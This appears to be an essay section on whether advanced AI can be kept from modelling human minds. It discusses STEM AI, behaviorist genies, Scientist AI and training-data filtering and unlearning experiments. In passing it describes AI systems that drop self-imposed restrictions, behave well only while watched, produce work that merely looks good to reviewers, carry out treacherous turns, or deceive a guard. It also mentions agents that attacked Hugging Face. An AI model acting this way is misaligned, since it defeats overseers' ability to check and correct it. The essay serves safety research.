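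None of these people resembles a system that models only physical objects. People with psychopathic traits attribute beliefs and desires to others all the time, and the traits vary by degree across the population. Autistic people differ widely in how easily they work out what others think. Difficulty with this is not a lack of concern, as some autistic adults' aversion to dishonesty illustrates. The human evidence shows that understanding and concern are partly separate, but it cannot show how an agent with no understanding of minds would behave.

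### How much depends on what the agent wants

An object-only system could partly protect people without understanding them. Its designers could give it the goal of keeping the guard's pulse and breathing normal, which would rule out gas. But it might then lock him in a padded room, because it can't represent his wish to go home. Designers could also penalise the system for any large change to its surroundings. Kumar and Garrabrant list such measures of side effects among the safety methods that don't rely on human models. But a limit strict enough to prevent every harmful change would also prevent many welcome ones, and the system couldn't tell them apart. To care about someone deliberately, an agent has to represent what is good or bad from that person's point of view.

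Knowing what people value doesn't make an agent use that knowledge kindly. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* illustrates this with a multiple-choice exam that has five answers per question. Someone who guesses will score about 20%, while someone who knows all the answers can score 100%, or can avoid every right answer and score 0%. Likewise, an AI that knows exactly what people value could serve them better than an ignorant one or, if its goals are hostile, hurt them more.

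An agent that doesn't care about people falls between these extremes. Understanding minds could still restrain it, because an agent that understands threats is easier to deter. Dafoe and colleagues note that punishment often sustains cooperation among people, and that legal contracts work partly because each side faces a penalty for breaking them. An indifferent agent that models minds can foresee the penalty and behave well to avoid it, but only while it expects people to notice what it does and be able to respond.

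## Can a capable AI be kept from modelling minds?

Some AI systems already do useful scientific work without any model of people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, learned from protein sequences and structures, and its task doesn't require a concept of belief. Nobody has yet built a system that can reason about science in general, as a human researcher can, without knowing anything about minds. Some researchers have sketched designs for one, and others have tested ways to keep knowledge of a chosen subject, such as medicine or biological threats, out of a language model.

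### Two designs for a behaviorist genie

Arbital describes two broad ways to build a behaviorist genie, Yudkowsky's concept of an AI that is allowed to model minds only crudely. Either the AI keeps its own thinking within that limit, or engineers understand the AI thoroughly enough to enforce the limit themselves.

The self-policing genie might be able to rewrite its own code. Whenever it tries to predict something, it has to notice if the problem is turning into one about a mind, and then switch to an approved, simplified model. Its designers might need:

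- a class of human models too crude to have experiences of their own, and a reliable way to tell every time the AI is trying to model a person;
- a nonperson predicate (a test that certifies programs as definitely not people) that covers every hypothesis and subprogram the AI might use, has no loopholes, and still approves enough programs for the AI to work;
- a way to detect and stop attempts to model distant civilisations;
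- some assurance that the AI will keep these restrictions when it changes itself.

It is hard to tell when an AI is modelling people because people affect so much of the physical world. Suppose the genie must predict the water level in a city's reservoir, which drops whenever a popular football match reaches half-time. Its predictions could be better if it understood what viewers do during the break. Arbital's requirement covers this case because it applies to models of anything humans partly affect. Distant civilisations should be easier to exclude because we see no aliens, so leaving them out shouldn't distort the rest of the AI's model of the world.

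The restrictions also make the AI's predictions worse, so an AI that rewrites itself to predict better has a reason to drop them. Arbital considers an exception that would let the genie better model what its programmers intend, as long as the model isn't good enough to manipulate them. If Garrabrant is right that overseers can't tell honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking, nobody could check that the genie stayed within that limit.

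The other design starts from what Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* calls a known-algorithm AI. Such an AI modifies itself very little or not at all, so its makers mostly know how it works and how it represents the world. They would limit the kinds of model it starts with, then keep it from building models of humans elsewhere. People could also approve each new subject it wanted to think about, and never approve manipulating programmers. Arbital warns that this would take great vigilance if the AI tried to open a new area of human modelling every second. If each request took a minute to check, sixty people would need to be on duty at all times.

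Today's leading models are not known-algorithm AIs, because their makers know how they trained the models but not what methods the models learned. Prakash and colleagues needed a whole research project to trace how a few models answer simple questions about whether someone knows what is in a cup.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano said he would find it shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would happen only if all reasonable ways of controlling AI failed and the world either became very well coordinated or fell under the control of one well-coordinated group. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If an AI were under control until it started thinking about people, he would take that as a sign of a deeper fault that would cause trouble in some other way.

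The second doubt is convincing when applied to an AI that would turn on people if it understood them. It is less convincing as a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, because an AI with no hostile aims can still learn to produce work that looks better to reviewers than it is.

### STEM AI and its four tests

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described STEM AI, a design closer to current methods. The model learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its overseers use transparency tools to look inside it and check that it isn't modelling anything else. Hubinger judged each proposal by four criteria.

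| Criterion | Question | Hubinger's view of STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If the AI fully pursued its training goal, would people like the result? | Probably not |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce an AI that pursues that goal and not some other? | Unclear |
| Training competitiveness | Could a leading team build it without losing its lead? | Depends on how hard science is for machine learning compared with language or robotics |
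| Performance competitiveness | Could it do what people want advanced AI for? | A major weakness, though its scientific work could be extremely valuable |

STEM AI probably fails the first test because almost any goal gives a very capable system reasons to come into conflict with people. A system whose only goal was to solve equations could solve more of them if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off. Hubinger thought STEM AI might still be safe in practice if training never produced a system that planned this way.

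Confining an AI's thoughts to science isn't enough to keep it from creating something that models minds. If engineers ask it for a program that runs a factory, it could design a learning program without thinking about a single person, and that program could then learn about the workers. Hubinger suggested that developers could try to prevent the system from containing any process that searches for the best way to reach a goal, or make every such process "myopic", so that it chose each answer by a fixed standard and ignored the answer's effects on the world. He hoped that either would be easier if the system didn't model humans, because a system that models agents may be more likely to become one.

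Hubinger thought STEM AI would be useless for many jobs, since most jobs involve people. But he also thought advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could cure major diseases and be worth more than everything other kinds of advanced AI might offer.

#### Faster technology without safer AI

Hubinger also warned that STEM AI could make the world more dangerous even if it worked as intended. He saw helping people align the next advanced AI as one of the main uses for the first. According to him, STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that can't do this, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, which alignment requires. Its discoveries, such as better computer chips, could make advanced AI much easier to build without making that AI more likely to share human aims.

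STEM AI could instead work on technologies that help people do the alignment research. Hubinger's example is whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain. He was unsure whether this was possible or would help much. He also suggested that the owners of a STEM AI might gain such a large technological lead that they could afford to spend heavily on aligning other systems. However, nothing in the design makes them use their lead this way.

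### How models of minds return

An AI can learn about people even from training data that leaves them out. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even a task that seems to have nothing to do with people reveals something about whoever set it. The transit system is an obvious case, since it exists to carry passengers. But a system that solves thousands of chess problems may also learn that each has exactly one solution, often a surprising one. If it used this to solve the next problem faster, it would be using a fact about what people who compose chess problems like.

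The physical world contains similar clues. An unbroken vase on the floor of a busy corridor suggests that people have been walking round it on purpose. Shah and others have studied how an AI could learn what people want from such evidence. A system that models only objects might record just that vases in corridors tend to stay intact, but a more capable one could look for the reason.

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a computer program would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video, because text and video contain far more information about minds. For example, someone predicting the next sentence of a chemistry paper has to consider what its writers found surprising and which objections they expect.

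That approach works in Go, where a program can become superhuman by playing against itself. Garrabrant thought it might extend to parts of mathematics and physics. Donald Hobson, an audience member at Garrabrant's conversation with Shah, suggested looking for problems that a computer with unlimited computing power could solve by brute force, such as differential equations, because a program can check the answers without human help. Garrabrant said he didn't know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner.

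Shah considered AlphaFold good evidence that AI can do some superhuman scientific work without learning from people. He would probably have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general this way, because learning reasoning from people seemed much easier than rediscovering it through something like evolution. Garrabrant replied that people can build what they know about good decisions into a system without making it study how humans actually decide.

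Planning could also reintroduce models of minds. A system that works on a proof for a month has to decide which approaches to spend time on, and this depends on what it expects to discover and how it will respond. To decide well, it may need a model of its own future reasoning. That is a model of an agent, though not a human one, and a system that understands one agent can more easily learn to understand others. Garrabrant thought a system might manage its own thinking without modelling itself in this way.

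### Experiments in withholding knowledge

Developers can try to keep knowledge of a subject out of a language model by filtering its training data, or try to remove that knowledge after training by altering the model, which is called "unlearning". So far, filtering has proved harder to undo.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the largest of these experiments, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats. One program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, and a second program judged the content of the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the second program and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

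The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on selected text. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on two medical exams, and in one answer a filtered model described bone cysts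 as a type of bacteria. Filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The reduction in medical ability grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for filtering larger ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table compares methods on models with about one billion parameters. The first two columns of figures show how much less probable the right answers to test questions were under each model than under an unfiltered one, so a higher number means more lost knowledge. The last column shows how much medical text it took for each model to match the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers.

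| Method | Medical knowledge lost | Biology knowledge lost | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and training in reverse | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning removed the most medical knowledge, but the effect was easy to reverse. Training in reverse made the ignorance about twenty times as hard to undo as document filtering did. Even so, undoing it took only 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion in the model's original training. These figures measure only how well the model predicts medical papers. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well past that point, the model was still worse at medical questions than the one trained on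 filtered documents.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that developers want to keep. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that the damage is greatest in the target material and smaller in the rest of the same subject, but still present in distant subjects.

### From medical facts to a general skill

These experiments withheld facts, whereas theory of mind is a skill that applies to almost every subject, so filtering may not work as well on it. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that don't require such knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

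Theory of mind resembles a tendency in that the evidence for it is spread widely through text. A filter on training data would have to remove novels, court judgments and most news reports, along with any chemistry paper that explains why an earlier team was mistaken. Removing words like "think" and "want" would not be enough. A version of the Sally and Anne story could say only that Sally put her marble in the basket and left, that Anne moved it to the box, and that Sally came back and looked in the basket. This version contains no word for a mental state, but a model that reads enough stories like it can learn that people search where they last saw things.

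Rathi and Radford acknowledge this limit. Their filter screens for medical content, but text without any may still improve a model's medical ability. They also note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from scraps quoted in English documents. A model could likewise learn something about minds from stories that slip through a filter.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the question or when the model could look it up. Similarly, a system with no training data about people might get past a guard if it read that the guard opens the door to anyone with a signed letter. In the study, a further safeguard stopped models from using information in this way, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

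Knowledge of minds would also be cheaper to restore than knowledge of biological threats, because text about people is available in any public library. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good text for the fine-tuning, and they note that one harmless dataset on biological threats, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

Removing the skill after training has not worked cleanly either. When Wu and colleagues altered models to disrupt belief tracking, most of the models also scored lower on an academic exam, especially in subjects such as business ethics. Some of the damage may have been specific to social reasoning, since business ethics depends on understanding people, but much of it was not.

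A model can also learn to talk differently about minds without losing the ability to reason about them. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that safety training makes models less willing to attribute minds to themselves and other things. When the researchers disabled the effects of that training, a model's rating of its own mind rose from 2.17 to 4.77, but its scores on two theory-of-mind tests barely changed. So if a system rarely mentions minds, an overseer can't conclude that it doesn't model them.

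More encouragingly, Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens filtered out could still recognise medical questions, and learned to refuse them better than an unfiltered model did. They suggest that the models only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. A system that knew little about people might likewise learn to refuse questions about them. But the filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so such a system might not be able to tell a harmless question about how crowds leave a stadium from one about how to deceive a guard.

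Developers could instead withhold a narrower set of facts, such as how their own company tests and monitors its models. Relatively few documents contain these facts, so they should be easier to filter out of the training data. The system would still have theory of mind and could guess what its overseers check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made such a guess when they tried to satisfy a check that apparently didn't exist. Withholding the facts might therefore sometimes make a system's behaviour stranger without making it safer.

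### Safer at first, more dangerous later

Even if developers could build a STEM AI, Shah thought it would be safer only up to a certain level of intelligence. In his conversation with Garrabrant, he compared it with an AI trained through iterated distillation and amplification, in which people guide how the system reasons. If both were somewhat more intelligent than humans, he expected the STEM AI to be less risky, because it would know too little about people to carry out a treacherous turn. If both were far more intelligent than humans, he was much more afraid of the STEM AI.

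A far more intelligent STEM AI that sought resources could quickly learn about people, and nobody would have taught it to care about what they want. The AI trained with human guidance would already know about people, but if the training had worked, it would really be trying to help them.

The filtering experiments partly fit this argument, because a model that lacked knowledge of a subject regained much of it from a very small amount of text. But in each case a person chose the text and ran the training. A STEM AI that never sees text about people and can't retrain itself would have to get around those limits before it could learn about people in this way.

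Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever. He wanted to use a STEM AI only until it produced technology that would let people solve the remaining problems more safely. As a deliberately silly example, he imagined turning Jupiter into a supercomputer, inventing a way to scan brains, and running a huge network of simulated people who consult one another. Hobson proposed running copies of AI safety researchers, who could work for a hundred simulated years while five minutes passed outside.

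Shah did not object to postponing the problem, though it worried him a little. Joe Collman, another participant, thought the hard part would come afterwards, because gaining control of the world does not make the next AI safe, a point close to Hubinger's warning. A temporary STEM AI helps only if people use the time to learn how to align its successor, and it can't do much of that work for them.

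Garrabrant's case depended on three claims: that an AI could do powerful scientific work without modelling people, that such work could be enough to save the world, and that the AI would be substantially safer than the alternatives. If each claim independently had a 40% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 6.4%. Garrabrant thought the combined chance was still high enough to deserve a lot of attention because he had no plan he considered likely to work. Shah was only slightly more pessimistic about each claim, but he thought the approach based on human guidance was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Their disagreement about STEM AI therefore came mainly from how much they trusted people to oversee an AI that understands them.

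The plan also depends on halting the system's development in time. Nobody knows how intelligent a system can become before its ignorance of people stops protecting them, and a system that has begun to learn about people may look no different from outside. If the system is profitable, its owners would also be under pressure to keep making it more capable.

### Removing goals instead of knowledge

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different restriction. Their Scientist AI may learn about anything, including people, but has no goals of its own. One part produces theories that could explain the available data. The other uses these theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. Bengio and colleagues want it to explain the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone.

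Scientist AI would need theory of mind. If a worker says that a drum is empty, the system has to consider whether he is right, mistaken or lying, which means reasoning about what he believes and wants. Because it can reason about people, it could help with the alignment research that STEM AI has to avoid. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

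| | STEM AI | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| What designers leave out | Knowledge of people | Goals |
| May learn from human text | No | Yes |
| Can help align later systems | Hardly at all | Yes |
| How the restriction could fail | The system learns about people | The system starts pursuing goals |

Keeping goals out of an AI may be as hard as keeping out knowledge of minds. Microscope AI is a proposal in which people study what a predictive model has learned instead of letting it act. In discussing it, Hubinger asked whether anyone can really separate modelling from planning. A model asked "What is the best action for this person to take?" has to search for the best action, as a planner does. Its designers would have to rule out such questions or find a way to answer them safely.

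A person can also supply the missing goal. Someone could ask Scientist AI which of twenty letters would be most likely to persuade the storeroom guard to hand over the drum, and then send that letter. A short program could do the same by repeatedly querying Scientist AI for the most promising action, carrying it out and feeding back the result. Together, the program and Scientist AI would be an agent that models minds, even though Scientist AI has no goal of its own.
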